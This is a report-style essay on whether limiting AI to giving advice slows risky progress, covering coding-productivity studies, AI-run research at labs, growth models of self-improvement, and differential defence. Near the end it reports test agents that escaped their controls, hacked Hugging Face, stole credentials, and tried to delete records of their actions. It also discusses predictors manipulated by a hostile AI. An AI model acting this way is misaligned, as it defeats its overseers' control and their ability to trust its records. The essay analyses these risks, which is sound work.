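Most of the figures that AI companies published in 2026 measure delegated work, so they provide little direct evidence about advice. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of programming tools, which helps to sort the evidence. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, and she accepts or ignores each suggestion. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit files alongside her. Autonomous agents work on a task alone until it is finished.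 Autocomplete gives advice, while both kinds of agent do delegated work.

A modern advice-only AI could do much more than autocomplete because it could write a whole program for somebody to read and run. Unlike an agent, it could not run the program itself, see the error and try again. A good adviser's contribution therefore probably falls between the figures for autocomplete and those for agents.

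Demirer and colleagues combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which tool. Their sample included more than 100,000 programmers, and they compared each one who adopted a tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. People who adopted autocomplete wrote 228 per cent more lines of code, but made only 36 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and published only 10 per cent more releases (packaged versions that other people can use). For those who adopted all three generations of tools, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

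The likely reason is that people still had to review the code, combine it with other work and decide what to publish. The researchers estimated how easily AI output can replace this human effort, and got an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which is low. In the kind of formula they used, the output of one stage of the work is

Y = (a × C^(−3) + (1 − a) × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where C is the supply of code, H is human effort and a is the weight on code. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If C and H both start at 1 and have equal weight, an unlimited supply of code raises Y by only 26 per cent.

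AI research may keep more of the gain from these tools than ordinary software development does. A researcher can learn from an experiment even if nobody publishes the code, so counting releases would understate her progress. Programmers in the study also chose when to adopt the tools, so it wasn't a controlled experiment.

A randomised trial from the previous year avoids that problem, and it found that AI slowed programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether each task allowed AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in. Those tasks took 19 per cent longer than tasks without AI. The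 programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

That last finding is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), which also ran the trial, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times, for how much more valuable their work had become. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the trial's results.

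The trial is now out of date, and its successor had problems. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and the newcomers finished 4 per cent faster. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower for the first group and from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower for the second.

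METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take a person 20. The trial therefore left out much of the work where AI helps most. By then many participants were also using agents, sometimes several at once, so even a reliable result would not have isolated the effect of advice.

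Gains were larger at a company that strongly encouraged its staff to use AI than in either trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to check before it becomes part of the product. Merged pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

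To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each person's output after they started using it with the trend among colleagues whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though these methods may miss gains that build up with practice. Pull requests also grew larger, so people had not simply split the same work into more pieces.

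By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests, so this too is mainly evidence about delegated work. Human reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers did more of the reviewing instead. The firm did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence that quality held up, but that measure would miss defects that take years to cause trouble.

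*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for the same pattern in 2,135 public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with such signs. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate was below 30 per cent for a group the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. But only about half of that group's work was already being reviewed in early 2024, before agents were in use.

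### AI research by agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of how much of its own research AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rates its work on a six-level scale, AL0 to AL5, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. AL5 means full autonomy.

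In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. These levels describe who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Little of the work was advice. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions within seconds, and a second system passed only about 50 cases a week to people.

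The figures are Anthropic's own, based on its Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems comparable to what its employees have, which would make later figures easier to trust.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

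The agents still needed a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and no outsider has checked the results. Companies gain from appearing to be ahead, although OpenAI published these figures while its chief scientist was calling for a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

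Part of OpenAI's account describes something close to advice. Researchers increasingly ask agents for technical help, and staff say the agents are very good at working out why an experiment failed. Fewer people now post questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. An advice-only AI could give much of this help if the researcher gave it the error messages and applied the fix herself.

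Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

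The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' ideas, and tested them on small datasets they built by hand or generated artificially. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design, and they finished with more than half the model budget unspent. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

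Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already settled on their own approach. The team plans to test newer models. But the result is more encouraging for advice than it looks, because an experienced researcher would have noticed on the first day that the datasets were too small and told the agent to find better ones. If AI can do the engineering but lacks judgement about what is worth doing, people who supply that judgement could get a lot of useful work from it.

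Models may be improving at this kind of judgement too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This is closer to pure advice than anything else Anthropic or OpenAI has measured, because a model that only picks the next step leaves a person to take it. But the figure is again the company's own, and making a single good decision is much easier than keeping a project on course for six days.

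### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Economists have since worked out what has to be true for this to happen. Let A stand for software efficiency, so that A doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, became about 700 times cheaper in this sense by 2026. A simple model of such progress is

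growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ says how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β says how much harder it gets to find improvements once people have made the easy ones. If R stays the same, growth slows down as A rises.

Good's argument depends on R rising as well, because better AI does more of the research. If research effort doubles every time efficiency doubles, R can stand in for A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

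A^(λ − β)

Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, every doubling of A makes growth about 19 per cent faster. If β is 0.75 instead, every doubling makes growth about 16 per cent slower, and there is no explosion however good the AI becomes.

### When people must do part of the work

The condition above assumes that AI can take over the research completely. If it only gives advice, people still have to do some share of the work, and by the bottleneck formula research effort can never rise above 1/(1 − p) times its starting level, where p is the share that advice speeds up. Once R approaches this ceiling, it stops growing and only the A^(−β) term continues to change. Growth in efficiency then slows, even if λ/β is well above 1. With a fixed number of researchers, advice can multiply the rate of progress by at most

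(1 / (1 − p))^λ

The table compares several cases. In all of them, λ = 0.5, β = 0.25, and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. For simplicity, the advice takes full effect immediately.

| Who does the research | Time to make software 100 times as efficient | Time for the next hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The same people without AI | 7.9 years | 25 years |
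| The same people with advice, p = 0.6 | 5 years | 16 years |
| The same people with advice, p = 0.9 | 2.5 years | 7.9 years |
| AI, with effort rising in step with efficiency | 2.5 years | 9 months |

The first hundredfold improvement takes as long with very good advice as with full automation, because advice gives its full speedup from the start, while automated researchers begin no faster than people. The second hundredfold improvement takes people with advice about ten times as long as it takes automated researchers. On these assumptions, advice cannot produce an explosion, but it could bring a far more capable successor five years earlier, and people might choose to run that successor as an agent.

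The exponents in the table are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If λ and β were both 0.5, automated research would take 4.2 years for each hundredfold improvement and would never accelerate. The table may also understate the value of advice. The exponent λ is low partly because people working in parallel get in one another's way, which isn't a problem for one person who thinks ten times faster. If her extra speed counted in full, the limit on the gain from advice would be 1/(1 − p) itself.

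The limit on how much advice can speed up research can also change. A researcher can start a week-long training run with a single command, so acting on advice takes her almost no time. Her time goes into deciding whether the advice is good. If checking takes 10 per cent as long as the original work, research can go at most ten times faster, and if people halve their checking, the limit rises to twenty times. If they stop checking altogether, there is hardly any limit, but the AI is then an adviser in name only, as it was when the warehouse manager approved its forty daily proposals without reading them.

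Companies are already under pressure to check less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's work by mid-2026, which Anthropic described as a case of Amdahl's law. The software firm that He and colleagues studied responded to the same bottleneck by letting AI review most of the code. Neither company was trying to limit its AI to giving advice, but a company that was would face the same pressure, and would lose more time by resisting it as its model improved.

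Companies can also keep R rising by hiring more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If λ/β is 1, tripling the number of researchers every year is enough to keep efficiency tripling too. But a company that started with 1,000 researchers would need 729,000 after six years. Advice may help a little by making more people useful. In He and colleagues' study, the managers, many of whom had written little code before, increased their output by about 86 per cent, more than any other group.

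### Is the loop strong enough to accelerate?

Eth and Davidson make the strongest case for acceleration in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They argued that past returns to research on AI software are high enough for the feedback loop of AI improving AI to overcome diminishing returns, even without new computer chips. Their scenario starts with AI that can do all AI research, so it does not apply to AI that only gives advice, but their estimate of the returns is relevant to both. Davidson and Houlden later added other factors to the model, including how far software still is from its practical limits.

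If growth has been steady, λ/β can be estimated from historical data. Steady growth means that rising effort exactly offsets increasing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of A divided by that of R. Cunningham and colleagues took both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of about 1. A ratio of 1 is the boundary between acceleration and slowdown, so if the data contain even small errors, the true ratio could be on either side.

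They then asked whether research effort rises in step with software efficiency. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about four and a half points to the index, so for research effort to double as well, each point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have to get about 15 per cent more research done just by switching models.

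The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still hard to distinguish from zero, and Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of it. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be about 4 per cent per point. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger.

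This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. One estimate they cite is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make λ/β about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, which is less than the gain Anthropic's engineers report. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

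The same calculation shows when the loop would stop for an advice-only AI. Suppose its advice made research 15 per cent more productive with each point, enough to keep the loop going. If people still had to do a tenth of the original work themselves, research could become at most ten times as productive. At 15 per cent per point, it would reach that limit after about 16 points, which is the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

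Progress may also depend on resources that neither an adviser nor an agent can supply by thinking, such as the computing power AI researchers need to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and the rest for the final training of its models. If ideas come ten times faster but the number of chips stays the same, most of the ideas will have to wait. The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

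Eth and Davidson replied to this objection in advance. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments as A rises. This works if small experiments reveal what will happen in large models, but research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length, suggests that they often may not. Improvements in training methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Some of the best ideas therefore help only at a scale that takes a lot of compute to test, and a company with better ideas but no new chips would eventually stop making progress.

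An acceleration could also stall because AI improves some parts of the work and not others. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one of them, training becomes at most twice as efficient. AI may be best at problems where a computer can score the answer quickly, such as making existing programs run faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect the first acceleration to be in narrow abilities like this. A successor that was much better at optimising software, but only slightly better at everything else, would be less dangerous than one would expect from the rise in efficiency, unless it also found a method that led to broader improvements.

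These limits apply to agents as well as advisers. An agent can work all night, but if the chips are busy, it has to wait for its experiments as a person would. The more computing power limits the speed of research, the less an agent gains over an adviser, and the less people would slow AI development by taking away an AI's power to act.

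## Is faster technical progress more dangerous if defences speed up too?

Advice that speeds up a dangerous technology can also speed up the defence against it. A model that helps one person design a pathogen can help another design a vaccine, and a model that speeds up AI research might also help people learn to control the results. The danger depends on how long the world has the threat without a working defence.

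Suppose a weapon needs 20 years of research, while the defence against it needs 15 years of research and then 10 years of deployment, when people build factories, train staff, pass laws and distribute the product. The world is exposed for five years. If AI makes everything go five times faster, the weapon arrives after four years and the defence after five, so the gap shrinks to one year. But if only research goes five times faster, the weapon still arrives after four years, while the defence takes three years of research and ten of deployment, so the gap grows to nine years.

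| What speeds up | Weapon arrives after | Defence is in place after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years | 25 years | 5 years |
| Everything, five times | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| All research, five times | 4 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| All research five times, deployment twice | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Only research on the defence, five times | 20 years | 13 years | None |

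If all research goes s times faster and deployment goes d times faster, the gap in years is

10/d − 5/s

If deployment doesn't speed up, faster research widens the gap towards ten years, the full time that deployment takes. If research went five times faster, deployment would have to go about 1.7 times faster to keep the gap at five years, and ten times faster to close it.

The example is unfair to defenders in one respect, because it assumes that advice could speed up all the work on the weapon. If ten of the weapon's 20 years were laboratory work that advice could not shorten, it would arrive after 12 years instead of four, and the gap would be one year. Faster research is most dangerous when the threat depends mostly on thinking and the defence depends mostly on installation. The uplift trials showed that a biological weapon takes a lot of laboratory work, but an attacker may need to succeed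 only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

### Threats that have no defence

For some technologies, defences might never catch up. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented.

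He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably settle the most serious conflicts between states. People also have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

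Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from circulation. Among billions of people, hundreds might each destroy a city, though no single bomber would destroy civilisation.

A weapon does not have to be easy to make to threaten civilisation if one use does enough damage. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If such teams could each make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. He expects civilisation to last only a few years if they could instead make a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. Small improvements in a novice team's chances therefore matter much more for pathogens than for bombs.

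Other black balls would cause harm through the incentives they create. A technology that let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces without fear of retaliation might lead two frightened governments into war, even if neither wanted to destroy anything.

A period of vulnerability ends when people can afford a technology that prevents unacceptable damage. If no such technology is possible, the world stays vulnerable, and faster progress only makes the vulnerability start sooner. Bostrom thinks that protection would then require extremely effective policing, probably with constant surveillance, or much stronger global governance, or both. He acknowledges that either could be abused. Both also take a long time to set up. A reliable surveillance system would take many years, whereas somebody might work out how to misuse a newly published result within days.

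Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. This is a fair objection to claims that the trend is already visible, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, because a civilisation that still exists would by definition have no black ball in its record.

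### When going faster is safer

Slowing down also has dangers. Bostrom's earlier book, *Superintelligence*, distinguishes state risks from step risks, which the Effective Altruism Forum article *State vs. step risk* summarises. A state risk comes from remaining in a particular situation, so it grows with time. For example, the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. A step risk comes from the change to a new situation, and its size generally does not depend on how long the change takes. Faster progress reduces state risks, but there is no general reason to favour speed or delay for step risks.

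According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. On that view, hurrying adds little safety. The same discussion notes that speed looks better to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since many of them will die this century unless better technology saves them. Bostrom returned to that perspective in a 2026 working paper on the best timing for superintelligence, which Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration.

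Economists have made a more general case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce human welfare to roughly nothing. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard, the probability per year of such a catastrophe at that level. The cumulative risk X adds up the hazard over all time, and the probability of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Since each level of technology lasts only until people move on to the next,

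X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where dA/dt is the speed of progress. Greater speed makes every term smaller, because civilisation spends less time at each level.

Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year for the next 20 years and 1 per cent a year for the 50 years after that, until a discovery makes the world safe. Then X is 0.52 and the chance of survival is about 59 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, X halves and the chance of survival rises to 77 per cent. But the dangerous period starts after ten years instead of 20, so the risk over the first 20 years rises from 2 to about 10 per cent. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down even when speeding up would improve the chance of survival over the very long term.

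If technology never advances again, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If the hazard never falls fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard, X, finite, a temporary acceleration doesn't change the chance of survival.

The result assumes, among other things, that the acceleration is "sector-neutral", meaning that it affects all kinds of technology alike. Honest advice is unlikely to do that, since it shortens thinking much more than building. The acceleration was sector-neutral in the case where the five-year gap shrank to one year, but not in the case where the gap grew to nine years.

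Another assumption concerns policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable regardless of technology. The hazard at time t is proportional to

(1 + t)^(k − 2)

where k sets the pace of progress and the −2 comes from the safety measures. If the hazard starts at 5 per cent a year and k is 0.5, X comes to 0.1, and civilisation has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If k is 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that X is infinite. The chance of getting through the first century is then about 40 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. This is much the same problem as research that outruns deployment.

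Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that good policy would change as people grow richer, rather than follow a fixed timetable. Extra consumption matters less to richer people and staying alive matters more, so they will give up a larger share of their income for safety. Risk could then rise at first and later fall, as pollution has in some countries. Faster growth would make the safer period come sooner. People who expect to be much richer also have more to lose, which is a reason to spend more on safety now.

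Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, objected that fear of a rival can still drive people to spend money on war and dangerous technology, however rich they become. He made this argument in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an earlier version of the work. His argument seems to me to fit history, because rich countries built the largest nuclear arsenals.

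 The planner in the growth model weighs safety against consumption for the whole world, and no such planner exists.

The third assumption is that the danger comes from having a technology and not from developing it. A laboratory accident or the first run of a poorly understood AI is a risk of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. If everything goes s times faster, the direct effect is to multiply cumulative risk by

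s^(ζ − 1)

When ζ is 1, speed makes no direct difference to the risk, because people run the same risky experiments either way. When ζ is 1.5, going five times faster multiplies the risk by about 2.2. ζ could be that high if people who run many experiments at once have less chance to learn from each. Nobody has measured ζ for AI research or biology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of a newer version, from December 2025, that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stopping all progress, but it has little bearing on an acceleration that favours research over deployment.

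### Speeding up the defence first

The last row of the table shows a way to avoid the danger that does not depend on the overall speed of progress. If AI speeds up only research on the defence, the defence is in place seven years before the weapon arrives. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. He argues that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues took up the idea in 2022 under the name differential technology development.

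People can follow the principle even if they will eventually invent everything that is possible, because they can still influence the order. Bostrom's examples of protective work include monitoring disease outbreaks, filtering air and detecting secret weapons programmes. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. Scientists often reply that somebody else will make a discovery if they don't. Bostrom answers that their work would be a waste of time if it didn't bring the discovery forward at least a little, and that even a month can matter if a technology is dangerous in every month before defences are ready. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent in each such year, the risk over nine years is about 17 per cent.

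People can only do this if they can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous, and the inventor of the garage fusion generator could not. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković's reply to Bostrom, proposes a map of possible technologies that would show which ones are dangerous. An advice-only AI might be good at drawing such a map. But the map would also be a list of promising weapons, so its makers would have to be careful about who saw it.

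An advice-only AI makes differential development easier in one way, because its owner can choose which questions it answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how people might use such a system to reduce the risk from AI itself. The paper starts from the idea that a language model may be best understood as a predictor of what people would observe, such as text on the internet. Users "condition" the model by giving it part of an observation, and it predicts the rest. If they show it a researcher starting a project and ask what she has written a year later, it has to predict the work she did in between. This way, people could read the results of safety research that nobody has done yet.

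The predictor has no goals and answers honestly, but its answers can still be dangerous. If it expects that a hostile AI might be writing papers by the date in question, an accurate prediction may be one of that AI's papers, including any attempt to manipulate the reader. More ambitious requests are riskier. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 per cent chance to futures with such an AI, which would publish a convincing false solution to AI safety in half of them. If human researchers would publish a full solution in only 1 in 10,000 of the other futures, about 98 per cent of the predicted solutions would come from the hostile AI. If people instead ask for a modest advance that human researchers would make in one in ten of the other futures, and the AI would still publish a fake in half of its own, the share falls to about 5 per cent.

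Asking for too little is also risky, because another developer may build something dangerous in the meantime. Hubinger and colleagues expect powerful predictors to shorten the time before that happens, since anyone with a similar model could ask it how to build more capable AI. A careful team would have to use its lead quickly, and the plan fails if rivals, or curious members of the team, ask careless questions of the same kind of model. Hubinger and colleagues suggest starting early with weaker models, such as one that imitates a single researcher on her best days. They also suggest asking for warnings. If a predictor shows a ruined world after the launch of a new AI, that is a good reason to cancel the launch. A thriving world proves little, because the model predicts only what cameras would record, and a hostile AI could tamper with the cameras.

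The proposal is theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether their description fits models trained with reinforcement learning, as today's leading models are. But it shows that AI safety may have an advantage over biology, because a company might deploy a new safety technique in its next model within months, rather than the ten years in the example. Every leading developer would still have to adopt the technique, which depends on agreement between rivals.

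### Can institutions keep up?

Much of the disagreement about speed concerns how quickly governments, companies and other organisations can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times faster. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

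If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if technology advanced ten times faster, people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules. They compare the result to ordinary technological change in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers might help people make better decisions, but people would still have to read the advice and agree on what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some preparations, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, have to begin before the acceleration does, though they do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

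The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about the pace. A course guide from Aalborg University associates them with the view that AI is a gradual technological transition that existing institutions can manage. Even if laboratories make rapid progress, organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, which gives everyone else time to adapt.

Both sides can accept that institutions change slowly, but they disagree about whether this delays the danger. Slow diffusion is reassuring about harms that need wide adoption, such as mass unemployment, because they can't arrive before it. It is much less reassuring about a weapon that one group can build in secret. Slow diffusion also delays defences, and the gap grew to nine years because the hospital system took ten years to adopt a new one. Attackers also need time to learn to use AI well, as the novices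 in the laboratory trial did, but defenders can't count on all of them being slow.

Slowing research would help if deployment is the problem. In the example, halving the speed of all research would close the gap, because the weapon and the defence would both arrive after 40 years. Similarly, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The delay would make people safer only if they used the time to prepare, and they would live with existing state risks for longer.

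Current evidence on software fits both views. AI tools raised commits far more than releases among the programmers Demirer and colleagues studied. MacAskill and Moorhouse could cite the commits as evidence that technical work is moving faster than everything else, while Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the releases to argue that the effects on the world arrive slowly.

Comparing delays for attackers and defenders would be more informative. For defences, researchers could track the time from a working vaccine design to mass vaccination, or from the discovery of a software flaw to most users installing the fix. For threats, they could track the time from the first expert demonstration of a dangerous technique to its first use by people with little training. If AI shortens the delay for threats much more than the delay for defences, MacAskill and Moorhouse are right to worry. If both shrink together,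 or if attackers face the same obstacles as everyone else, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case. The quick approval of Covid vaccines shows that deployment can go much faster in an emergency, but by then the virus had spread around the world.

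## What does removing the power to act achieve, and can the restriction last?

An AI that cannot act is usually slower than one that can, because a person has to carry out every step. Slowing an attacker down is useful when a defence takes years to install. The restriction also prevents some harms almost completely.

### Harms that need an agent

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards but with controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days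 and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to find a way past a common hacking test.

Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* describes two more incidents, both on 19 July. Some agents escaped their test environment and got into other OpenAI systems, and others stole credentials from the company and tampered with its cloud systems. Agents also tried to delete or alter records of their actions. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

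An advice-only AI could not have done any of this by itself. It could have proposed an attack on Hugging Face, but an employee would have had to read the proposal and carry it out against a company that had never agreed to take part. People also could not have kept up with that many agents. At one minute per message, one person would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to read the 70,000 messages.

These agents were doing things that OpenAI did not want, but the restriction also helps when an AI is honest and has no goals of its own.

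| Harm | If the AI can act | If it only gives advice |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins that nobody ordered | Hundreds of agents can attack at once | Somebody has to carry out each step, and can refuse |
| Repeated mistakes | Software can make thousands before anyone notices | People make them at the speed they work |
| Hacking by people with little skill | They can hand over the whole job | They have to follow instructions and deal with whatever goes wrong |
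| An AI that spreads to other computers | It can copy itself | Somebody has to copy it |
| A biological weapon | It can order supplies, but people do most of the laboratory work | People do the same laboratory work and also order the supplies |

Restricting an AI to giving advice removes nearly all of the danger that it will carry out break-ins itself. The restriction probably does little to reduce the danger of a biological weapon, because an equally capable agent that can't do physical work needs skilled people almost as much as an adviser does.

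### A predictor without goals

An AI that loses the power to act keeps any goals it has, and it could still choose its answers for their effect on readers. The most developed current attempt to solve this problem is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helps to lead. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and "affordances", the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is meant to have few affordances, like an ordinary advice-only AI, and also no goals.

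The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for which words are likely to come next, so if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on it would start to repeat them.

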